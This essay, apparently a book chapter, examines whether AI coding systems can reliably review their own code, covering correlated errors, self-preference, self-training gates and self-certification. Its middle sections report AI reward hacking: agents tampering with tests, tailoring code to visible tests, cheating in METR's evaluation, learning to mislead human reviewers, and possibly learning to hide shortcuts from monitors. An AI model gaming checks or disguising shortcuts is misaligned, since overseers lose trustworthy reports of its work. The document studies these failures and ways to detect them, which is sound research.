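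In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately but used the same specification, which Knight and Leveson had revised after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

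The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs were wrong on 1,255 of the cases, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two of the 1,255, eight programs were wrong. Programs from different universities also failed together, so studying at the same university can't fully explain the shared failures.

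About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several mistakes that others also made.

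Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that compilers and tests may remove unusual faults more easily than common ones. If the second suggestion is right, the faults left after the author's tests are disproportionately ones that another reader will also miss.

The experiment used a single problem, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than the theory predicts, not that the method never works. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

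*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used the same specification with 23 models, five coding agents and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Of those programs, 27 never failed on a million random cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

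Using a different vendor's agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written with the same agent and 55% of pairs written with different agents. Many programs, across all three languages, made the same geometrical mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore proposes separate measures of how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs.

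Ron and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about N-version programming. When they let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases. That drop overstates how much voting helps a typical program, because one very bad program caused more than half of the individual failures. The others averaged 173 failures each. No trio failed more than 419 times, so voting protected against the bad program, but it could not remove a mistake that at least two of the three programs shared. All 11 admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex were free of failures, so using Codex alone would have worked better than voting, but a company without a reference program would not have known to choose it.

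### Shared errors and self-preference in models

Reviewing code is a different task from writing a rival program, and most of the evidence on how models' judgments overlap comes from tasks other than code review. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in 2025, largely on multiple-choice questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports their finding that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would agree by chance a third of the time.

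Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors. A company that chooses the most accurate models as its writer and reviewer may therefore be choosing models that share more errors. Some of the correlation may come from the questions, since people who write multiple-choice tests try to make wrong answers tempting. But specifications can be misleading too. If two models misread the shop's rule in the same way, their programs would agree on every order, and comparing the outputs would not reveal the mistake.

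Models also tend to favour their own work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which models rated their own text higher than comparable text from other sources. It also cites a 2026 study by Tsui of 14 open models, none trained for extended reasoning. These models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output but corrected identical mistakes that came from elsewhere. Tsui reports an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%.

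A shared misunderstanding and a preference for one's own work probably need different remedies. Hiding where the function came from might be enough if the system approves the `>` because it treats the function as its own. But if the system has misunderstood the rule, a fresh copy of the same model is likely to misunderstand it too.

### Retraining a model on code it has approved

These errors can have lasting effects if the system's approvals decide what it learns from next. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained models repeatedly on their own code and compared different ways of choosing which code to keep. (The first author is Xinyuan Song. The two review studies are by Song Tae-Eun.)

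They describe each way of choosing as a gate that accepts or rejects programs. For a given task, let p be the share of the model's output that consists of a particular program and a the probability that the gate accepts it. The program's share of the next training set is

accepted share = p × a / Z

where Z is the share of all the model's output for that task that the gate accepts. Suppose 40% of the shipping functions that a model writes are correct and 60% contain `>`. The equation gives these results:

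| Gate | Correct functions accepted | Faulty functions accepted | Correct share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half of the faults | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| Accepts nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Accepts very little | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Prefers the faulty version | 50% | 100% | 25% |

A strict gate is useless if it is equally strict with good and bad code. Song and colleagues prove more generally that when a model gives everything it is likely to write for a task the same chance of approval, training on the approved code is mathematically identical to training with no review. They call this the "rubber-stamp" regime. The gate in the last row is more likely to approve the faulty version, so it leaves the model with a worse training set than no gate would.

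They also prove a more encouraging result. Suppose that, for every program, the model's chance of approving it is within ε of an external reviewer's chance, and that the external reviewer accepts at least a share z of what the model writes. Then the two sets of approved code differ by at most 2ε/z, where the difference is found by taking the gap between each program's share of one set and its share of the other, and adding up these gaps. With ε at 0.05 and z at 0.5, the limit is 0.2, so the two sets share at least 90% of their content. If z falls to 0.1, the limit rises to 1, and they may share only half. The same small errors of judgment can therefore do more damage once the model's code has become worse.

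In the experiment, a model wrote code from a fixed set of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 samples, and the model then trained on them. This made up one round, and the main comparison lasted five. Besides no review, Song and colleagues tested these gates:

- The compile gate kept code that Python could compile.
- The quality gate rejected short or repetitive code.
- The perplexity gate kept the code that the model itself found most predictable.
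- The binary gate kept the quarter of samples for which the model most strongly preferred the label "good" to "bad".

Song and colleagues call the compile and quality gates "human-style" because their rules stay the same when the model changes, but no person reviewed anything. The perplexity and binary gates are self-review because the model that wrote the code also scored it.

The next table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt before training and after five rounds. Each cell lists the result for HumanEval+ and then for MBPP+, which are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more thorough tests. The last two columns show the fixed gate and the self-review gate that ended highest on HumanEval+.

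| Model | Before | No review | Best fixed gate | Best self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model scored far lower at the end than at the start, whichever gate it used. Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs checks from outside the model, but these scores are weak evidence for that. Three of the four models ended with their highest HumanEval+ scores under self-review. On MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama scored higher with no review than with either kind of gate in the table.

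The fixed gates were probably too weak for a fair test. The compile gate would accept both versions of the shipping function, because the one with `>` is also valid Python. For that fault, the gate is no more useful than a model that approves everything. A check has to be able to detect the fault as well as be independent of the writer.

Chance also seems to have affected the scores a great deal. Song and colleagues randomly reversed some of the compile gate's decisions for Qwen2.5-Coder. The model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score with no decisions reversed, 4% with 5% reversed, and 26% with 20% reversed. Damaging a useful gate should not improve the result, so I would not read much into differences of a few points between gates. They also used a single random seed for the runs they report.

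Song and colleagues claim that a model's self-approval can rise while its correctness falls. They say this happened most clearly with the binary gate, whose approval scores rose as the model got worse. However, that gate always kept a quarter of the samples, so its pass rate can't show the effect. The perplexity gate gives more direct evidence. It accepted more of SantaCoder's code as the model got worse, though it still rejected most of it. Its pass rate rose from 16.7% in the first round to 23.5% in the fifth, while the model's score fell from 7.9% to 6.1% on HumanEval+ and from 14.3% to 3.2% on MBPP+. For StarCoder2, the pass rate barely changed while the scores fell.

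After five rounds of self-review, only 32.0% of the code that Qwen2.5-Coder approved with the binary gate ran successfully, compared with 33.4% for the version trained with no review and 89.8% for the compile gate. By this measure, self-review had almost no effect. Yet the same model had the best HumanEval+ score in its row, so whether a program runs successfully is evidently a poor guide to its value as training data.

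SantaCoder, the main model, dates from 2023 and has 1.1 billion parameters, and the largest of the four models has 7 billion. All four learned by imitating their own code. A developer could instead add human-written code or reward programs that pass tests. A small amount of outside code may not be enough, since adding 5% verified outside code did not prevent the decline in one run. But decline isn't inevitable, since DeepSeekMath-V2, a far larger system, performed well on mathematics after training its verifier partly on the verifier's own verdicts.

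### Reviewing in a fresh session

The easiest remedy is to have the same model review the program in a new session, without the conversation that produced it, so the earlier reasoning can't influence the review. This should help if models approve their own code mainly because they recognise it or are biased towards their first answer.

Song tested this on 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them Python programs and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. He compared reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

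| Review by the same model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the original session, but not significantly better than reviewing once there. The fresh session scored much higher in the first of three runs, with an F1 of 37.2% against 25.7%, but lower in the second. Song withdrew one run of the original-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so he could not confirm that a model had produced them. Including that run would have made the fresh session's advantage statistically significant.

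The errors found by the two kinds of review also overlapped by about 60%, roughly as much as in repeated reviews under identical conditions. Starting a new session does not seem to have removed the model's blind spots.

A reviewer who sees only the program, and not the shop's rule, can't know that an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free. The obvious compromise is to provide the specification but not the conversation. In Song's data, reviews that included the original request did no better than reviews without it, although the errors he planted included factual mistakes and contradictions that a reviewer could find without the request.

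### Reviewing with a different model

Song then had three models from other companies review the same work. The strongest, GPT-5.4, did not score significantly higher than a fresh session of Claude, and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude. On the Python programs, a fresh session of Claude outscored all three, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4.

Combining reviews from different models was more promising. One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. Both pairs had two reviews, so the number of reviews can't explain the difference.

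The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews could, however, come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work for which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The headline figures are also the highest that Song got from different pairings of the runs, which ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% for mixed pairs and from 30.0% to 42.7% for pairs of Claude reviews.

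Claude and GPT-5.4 were far from independent. In the headline comparison, Claude found 37.3% of the errors on its own and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%. Together they found 56.7%, whereas independent reviewers with the same rates would have found about 64%. The joint-miss formula, adapted for unequal miss rates, gives a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. If two reviewers with that correlation each missed 30% of faults, the 200-stage program would have about a 22% chance of ending up free of faults, compared with 5% for one reviewer and 41% for two independent reviewers.

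This estimate may be too low for the faults that matter most here. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors deliberately in separate sessions, so they were not mistakes it had failed to notice while writing. Planted errors can be used to test whether two reviewers miss the same faults, but not whether a reviewer misses the faults that the writer missed.

The study is also a single-author preprint with problems in its data, most of which Song discloses. The Claude reviews are available only as transcriptions, not as the model's raw output. The program that matched findings to the planted errors could give credit for naming the right line even if the reviewer had misunderstood the error. The work was in Korean, but most of Claude's reviews in the first run were in English, which may have reduced the credit they received. A partial check on data from another benchmark neither confirmed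 nor contradicted the main result.

Different models can also add false alarms of their own. Song attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool Claude had used did not exist.

The tests by Xiang and colleagues are better in one respect, because the faults in their competition programs were the writers' own mistakes. Each model also reviewed its own programs. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its 33 failures and broke 6 working programs, only slightly worse than Claude's 26 repairs and 5 breakages. Claude's small advantage may come from solving the problems afresh.

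When Claude wrote the programs, its own review repaired three and broke three, leaving its score unchanged, while GPT-5.5's review lowered the score by a statistically significant amount. These results suggest that choosing a strong reviewer matters more than choosing one that differs from the writer. They also give some support to the worry about shared errors, since each model left at least seven of Claude's ten faulty programs unrepaired. With so few programs, it's hard to tell whether the two models shared a blind spot or the problems were difficult.

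## Code optimised to pass the check

Shared blind spots let some faulty code through by accident. Training can make this worse because it rewards a model for whatever the checker accepts, so faulty code that passes gets the same reward as correct code. Getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking. It can happen without the model intending it, because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

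### What training does to a good checker

Suppose the online shop trains a model to write small pricing functions and rewards it for every function that passes a set of tests. Before training, 570 of every 1,000 functions are correct, and all of these pass. Of the 430 faulty functions, 400 fail and 30 pass. The next table uses invented numbers to show two ways the training could go if it continues until every function passes.

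| | Before training | After, same mix of accepted code | After, faulty code favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 570 | 950 | 600 |
| Faulty and rejected | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty and accepted | 30 | 50 | 400 |
| Share of faults caught | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of approvals that are right | 95% | 95% | 60% |

In the middle column, training has only removed the functions that the tests reject. The model is much better, and an approval is as reliable as before. But the tests can't detect any of the 50 remaining faults. If the shop had found before training that its tests caught 93% of faults, that figure would no longer apply.

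The last column is worse because the model has also become more likely to write faulty functions that pass. This can happen when correct code is hard to write and a shortcut is easy, since the model then finds the shortcut more often and gets more reward from it.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares two rival accounts of training with a faulty checker, one in which the model inherits the checker's mistakes and one in which training amplifies them. It looks for an explanation in the model's use of the same parameters for every task. In its experiments, reward hacking increased when a single shortcut worked on more tasks, and giving each task its own copy of the model removed this effect. Presumably a shortcut that works on many tasks is reinforced by all of them, while a correct solution may help with only a few. Whether hacking grew or shrank overall also depended on the size of the training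 steps, so neither account is always right.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of experiments with faulty checkers, reports that the harm from a checker's mistake also depends on whether the model ever produces the output that triggers it. In one experiment, leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.20. In another, on mathematics problems, training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the answers the judge wrongly accepted were empty. Testing the judge beforehand on ordinary answers, which aren't empty, would probably not have revealed this.

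A small share of reward hacking in the training examples can be enough to start a model hacking. The same review describes six models that learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and their real performance collapsed, while the other four hacked little or not at all.

### Wrong programs that people approve

The two-step proposal would train on people's verdicts, which a model can also learn to exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this by training a model with 7 billion parameters to solve programming problems and having people judge its programs before and after training.

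The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in for human approval. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This stand-in had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

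Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They could run the code and write their own tests, and they earned more for correct decisions. After the model was trained, they approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, although the programs were correct hardly more often. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They put no less effort into the later programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

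The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students stopped trying to follow the code and relied on tests. These programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to find. Training led the model to write fewer of the small, separate functions that make staged review possible and that had helped people repair programs in the earlier study by Wen and colleagues.

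The study is small, its model is old, and the statistical evidence that the students' error rates on programs rose is borderline (p = 0.049). The reward for code only imitated human verdicts. But in a parallel experiment on reading comprehension, the reward came from a model trained on real human judgments, and people's approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it misled people far less and wrote more correct programs. That suggests better verdicts would reduce the problem, and a careful reviewer with an afternoon would surely give better verdicts than a student with ten minutes. But the two-step proposal needs many thousands of verdicts, so giving reviewers an afternoon for each would be expensive.

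### Cheap, faithful and robust

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's widely used Qwen language models, gives the most detailed account of reward hacking in the training of coding agents. According to the team, a checker used in training must be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable checker is efficient enough to judge the enormous number of attempts that training produces. A faithful checker's verdicts reflect what the user wanted, not some narrower substitute. A robust checker remains accurate while a model is learning to satisfy it.

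The team argues that most checkers meet only two of these demands. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wanted. AI judges are cheap and can assess more of what the user wanted, but a model can learn to exploit them. The team considers expert human reviewers faithful and robust but too expensive. The results from Wen and colleagues cast some doubt on how robust human reviewers are, at least when they are in a hurry.

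The Qwen team tried a different checker for each of four types of work. It used test suites for repairs to existing software projects. For web pages, an AI model planned a series of clicks and inputs, a program carried them out in a live browser, and a judge scored the recordings against a checklist. Judges that saw only the code and fixed screenshots had been easy to exploit, because the model being trained learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. With the interactive judge, which scores what the page does, code length stayed stable.

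For everyday engineering, users served as the checkers. An AI model read 125,528 conversations between the company's engineers and a coding assistant and labelled each engineer's reply as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 3.5% of replies were approvals and 20.0% were rejections. A model trained on these labels solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations. The team calls users the most faithful verifiers, which is reasonable, but users can reject only the faults they notice.

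An AI agent assessed whole projects built from a written specification by listing the requirements and checking the code against them. Early versions of the agent often read the code without running it. Some repaired the code before judging it, or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four versions of a project 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but an even longer list of rules lowered the rate to 59.6%.

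### Monitoring for shortcuts

The team's main result on reward hacking is that passing a test suite doesn't show whether an agent debugged the project or got the answer another way, because the suite checks only the finished code. The team reviewed how its agents had worked and found several kinds of shortcut, including tampering with tests, tailoring code to the visible tests and looking up an existing solution.

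Most of these shortcuts didn't seem to help agents pass. Agents tailored code to visible tests in 30% of attempts, and passed less often than average when they did. They retrieved an existing solution in only 4.32% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall. Agents may turn to shortcuts more often on difficult tasks, so these figures can't establish how much each shortcut helped. Still, the most common shortcut isn't necessarily the one that training will reinforce.

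The team then added a monitor that examined each attempt for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer studied recent attempts and added new patterns to the monitor. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

| Share of attempts | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
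| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the two above it and doesn't appear in the team's table. It shows that a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the unmonitored model.

The improvement is large, but two details make it hard to say how much of it is real. First, "clean" means only that the monitor found nothing, and the model had trained to avoid triggering that same monitor. An attempt that used an unknown shortcut would count as clean. The team's regular updates make this less likely but can't rule it out. A second monitor not used in training would have given stronger evidence. Second, the comparison depends on when training stops. Without monitoring, the clean success rate fell sharply late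 in training, so part of the 20-point difference comes from the unmonitored model getting worse.

The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding their checkers.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a finished model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

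METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
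| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each of these figures is questionable. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark results, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

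METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The difference between 11 and 270 hours is a practical problem for a company that wants an AI system to check its own programs. METR had to decide which successes were real before it could say how capable the model was. A company that relies only on its test suite wouldn't know that it needed to make the same decision.

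### Whether checking is still easier than writing

*The Verification Horizon* starts from the claim that, for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than finding one, a reversal of the old rule. Six months earlier, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that "verification can be cheaper than generation". They argue that writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while refuting one usually takes a few well-aimed guesses and checks. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, their reviewer found a large share of the serious faults that people had already confirmed. Giving it more computation mostly reduced false alarms.

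These claims are compatible because they concern different tasks. OpenAI measured the cost of finding a fault that somebody had already found. The Qwen team is worried about how to build a code-acceptance rule that stays accurate while a model trains against it. In the invented pricing-function example, the tests caught 400 faults very cheaply before training, but we can't infer anything from that about the 50 faults left after training.

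The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem rather than measuring whether checking code has become harder than writing it. This 1953 result implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves as specified. It doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program. It also applied when people wrote all code by hand, so it can't explain a reversal that supposedly happened in the last few years.

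The experiment with whole projects is more relevant. Of the four models the team compared as evaluators, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, picking the best of up to four versions 70.4% of the time. But the versions it passed averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original projects' tests. Picking the best of several programs is evidently much easier than certifying that one of them works. The original tests are imperfect, which may explain some of the disagreement.

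OpenAI's data also give the Qwen team some support, because cutting the budget reduced the reviewer's performance more on Codex's code than on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. One possible reason is that training has already removed the faults that are easiest to find, although they didn't test this.

Showing that a program is wrong still seems easier than writing one, although the advantage may shrink when the program comes from a model trained against a similar checker. Neither source shows the same for approving a program. Self-certification depends on approvals, so OpenAI's result supports it less than the phrase "cheaper than generation" suggests.

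### Can the checker keep up?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to have AI systems help make AI safe, argues that people can train a model to solve a problem if they can verify the solution, but that otherwise training will teach the model to exploit flaws in their judgment. He was writing about arguments for how to make AI safe, where a panel of judges with a shared misconception would keep rewarding essays that agree with it. Code is an easier case, because whether a program charges 5 euros for an order of 50 doesn't depend on what the judges believe. But his objection applies in full to questions that only a person's or a model's opinion can settle, such as whether the shop's owner meant the limit to apply after vouchers.

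One response is to update the checker during training, as the Qwen team did with its monitor. But *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that penalising suspicious attempts can teach models to disguise their shortcuts, and that false alarms punish correct solutions. It proposes leaving the reward for a suspicious attempt unchanged, so that the model gains nothing by hiding the shortcut, and repairing the tests or environment that allowed the shortcut. Each repair must pass three automated checks, which confirm that the shortcut is blocked and valid solutions still pass.

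Both methods assume that something detects the shortcut. With either one, a fall in alarms could mean that the model has stopped taking shortcuts or that it has learned to take ones the monitor can't detect. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour. It also praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. Such training would give the model an incentive to conceal its intentions there.

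Another reply is to keep some checks out of training altogether. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programming tasks, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can use one set of tests while it works, and a second set stays hidden. The measure of reward hacking is

reward hacking gap = pass rate on the visible tests − pass rate on the hidden tests

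If the shop's function passes all the visible tests but only 70% of the hidden ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. A gap doesn't prove that the agent cheated. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the web page layout engine passed every public test, but it would also have had a gap because those tests barely covered floating elements. If both sets of tests omit an order of exactly 50 euros, the gap is zero but the fault remains.

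MacDermott (2025) makes the theoretical case for holding checks back in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. His example concerns tests of whether a whole AI system is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, but the arithmetic also applies to code. Suppose that 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model produce a good one, and that a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the developer trains models without using the test and keeps the first one that passes, then

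odds that a passing model is good = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 1

which is a 50% chance. If the developer instead trains the model to pass the test, and bad models can easily learn to pass, the chance probably stays at about 10%. MacDermott derives the 50% mathematically, whereas the 10% is his judgment of how training would behave.

Holding the test back is expensive because only 18% of the models in this example would pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, notes that developers may be unable to afford many discarded runs. It also argues that the runs aren't independent, because ideas from the same people tend to fail together. Each failure should therefore make the developer less confident in the remaining ideas.

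The response also disputes that holding a test back is always better. The odds that a passing model is good are the product of how well the test separates good models from bad ones and how common good models are. Training on the test usually makes it worse at separating them, but may also produce more good models. In MacDermott's example, if training made the test useless but raised the share of good models from 10% to more than 50%, a passing model would be more likely to be good than if the developer had held the test back. The Qwen team's monitor may be such a case, provided that most of its clean successes are genuine.

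A held-out test loses some of its value each time a developer changes the training in response to its results. MacDermott accepts this but says the damage is usually much smaller than from training on the test directly. OpenAI uses separate checkers for training and for everyday review, which gives some similar protection, though less than it might because the writer and reviewer are the same underlying model.

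The remaining reply is to have people audit a sample of what the checker accepts, so they don't have to judge everything the model writes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically when training raises a checker's reward while lowering correctness, and proposes a correction that uses audits of some responses to steer training away from errors the checker accepts. Under the conditions the paper derives, the correction both reduces reward hacking and improves correctness.

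The method depends on accurate audits, but the model's training may have made its faults hard for people to see. Suppose that 5% of accepted programs are faulty and auditors examine 20 at random. Perfect auditors would have a 64% chance of finding at least one fault. If the auditors instead approved 47.9% of faulty programs, as the students did after the model's training, the chance would be 41%. Auditing more programs would raise the chance of finding a fault, but the auditors would still report only about half of the faults in their sample. If their verdicts are then used to train the model, it can learn to get faulty programs past them as well.

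## What a system can establish about itself

The shop could also ask its AI system whether its approvals are reliable. The system is sound if every program it approves meets its specification. Suppose, for illustration, that the shop is initially 90% confident that the system is sound, and that a sound system would certify itself 99% of the time. Suppose also that an unsound system would do so 90% of the time, since whatever makes it overlook faults in programs will usually make it overlook its own unreliability too. A certificate would then raise the shop's confidence only to about 91%.

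### The value of a certificate

Bayes' rule gives the shop's confidence after the system has certified itself:

0.90 × 0.99 / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.891 / 0.981 ≈ 90.8%

The certificate adds less than one percentage point. A separate checker that also passes 99% of sound systems, but only 20% of unsound ones, adds nearly eight:

| Who gives the verdict | Sound systems that pass | Unsound systems that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
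|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system itself | 99% | 90% | 90.8% | 47.4% |
| A separate checker | 99% | 20% | 97.8% | 10.1% |

The two verdicts treat sound systems identically, so the whole difference comes from how often unsound systems pass. The rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of sound systems that pass / share of unsound systems that pass)

The ratio in brackets is 1.1 for the system's own certificate and 4.95 for the separate checker. A certificate with a ratio of 1 is worthless, however confident its wording is.

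A good track record can hide this. If the shop collected certificates from many such systems and later learned which systems were sound, it would find that 90.8% of the certificates were right, only slightly more than the 90% that would be right if every system were certified.

Asking the system again doesn't help much either. Seventeen independent certificates would be slightly stronger evidence than one pass from the separate checker, but repeated answers from the same system share whatever error produced the first. Asking once is still useful because a refusal would cut the shop's confidence to about 47%, though with these numbers the system would refuse less than 2% of the time.

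The failure rates that Zeng and colleagues measured imply that a coding agent's report of a completed step has a ratio of about 1.4 on average, and about 2.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. If the shop's certificate had the higher ratio, it would raise the shop's confidence from 90% to about 95%, so what a system reports about its own work can be useful evidence. But the shop can't learn the ratio from the system's own answers, because it needs some other way to find out which answers were wrong.

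A proof should be better evidence than a yes-or-no answer, because an unsound system can output "yes" as easily as a sound one but may be unable to produce a valid proof. Three theorems limit what such proofs can cover.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the Qwen team cited, is about what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have a property of this kind, such as meeting the shop's shipping rule, and others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has that property.

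To see why, suppose somebody had an algorithm that could decide, for every program, whether it charges the right shipping fee. Take any program A and any input i, and write this function:

```
def candidate(total):
    run A on input i, and ignore the result
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

`candidate` returns the right fee for every order if A finishes on input i, and never returns anything if A runs forever. The algorithm's answer about `candidate` would therefore show whether A finishes, for any A and i.

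No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program would finish. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes another program's code and works out whether that program would finish when given its own code. D then runs forever if the other program would finish, and finishes if it wouldn't. Given its own code, D would finish exactly when it doesn't, which is a contradiction.

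The same argument works for other properties. The only change is to replace the last three lines of `candidate` with a program that has the property, or with one that lacks it if a program that never finishes already has the property.

The theorem still allows people to prove particular programs correct. They can also build a checker that never accepts a faulty program, by having it reject any program it cannot prove correct. Such a checker will reject infinitely many correct programs, because if it rejected only finitely many, a programmer could add those as a list of exceptions and get the algorithm that the theorem rules out. Another option is a proof checker, which requires the author to supply the proof. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of states, though usually far too many to examine.

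Rice's theorem limits an outside checker as much as a system that checks itself, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The next two theorems concern self-checking specifically.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

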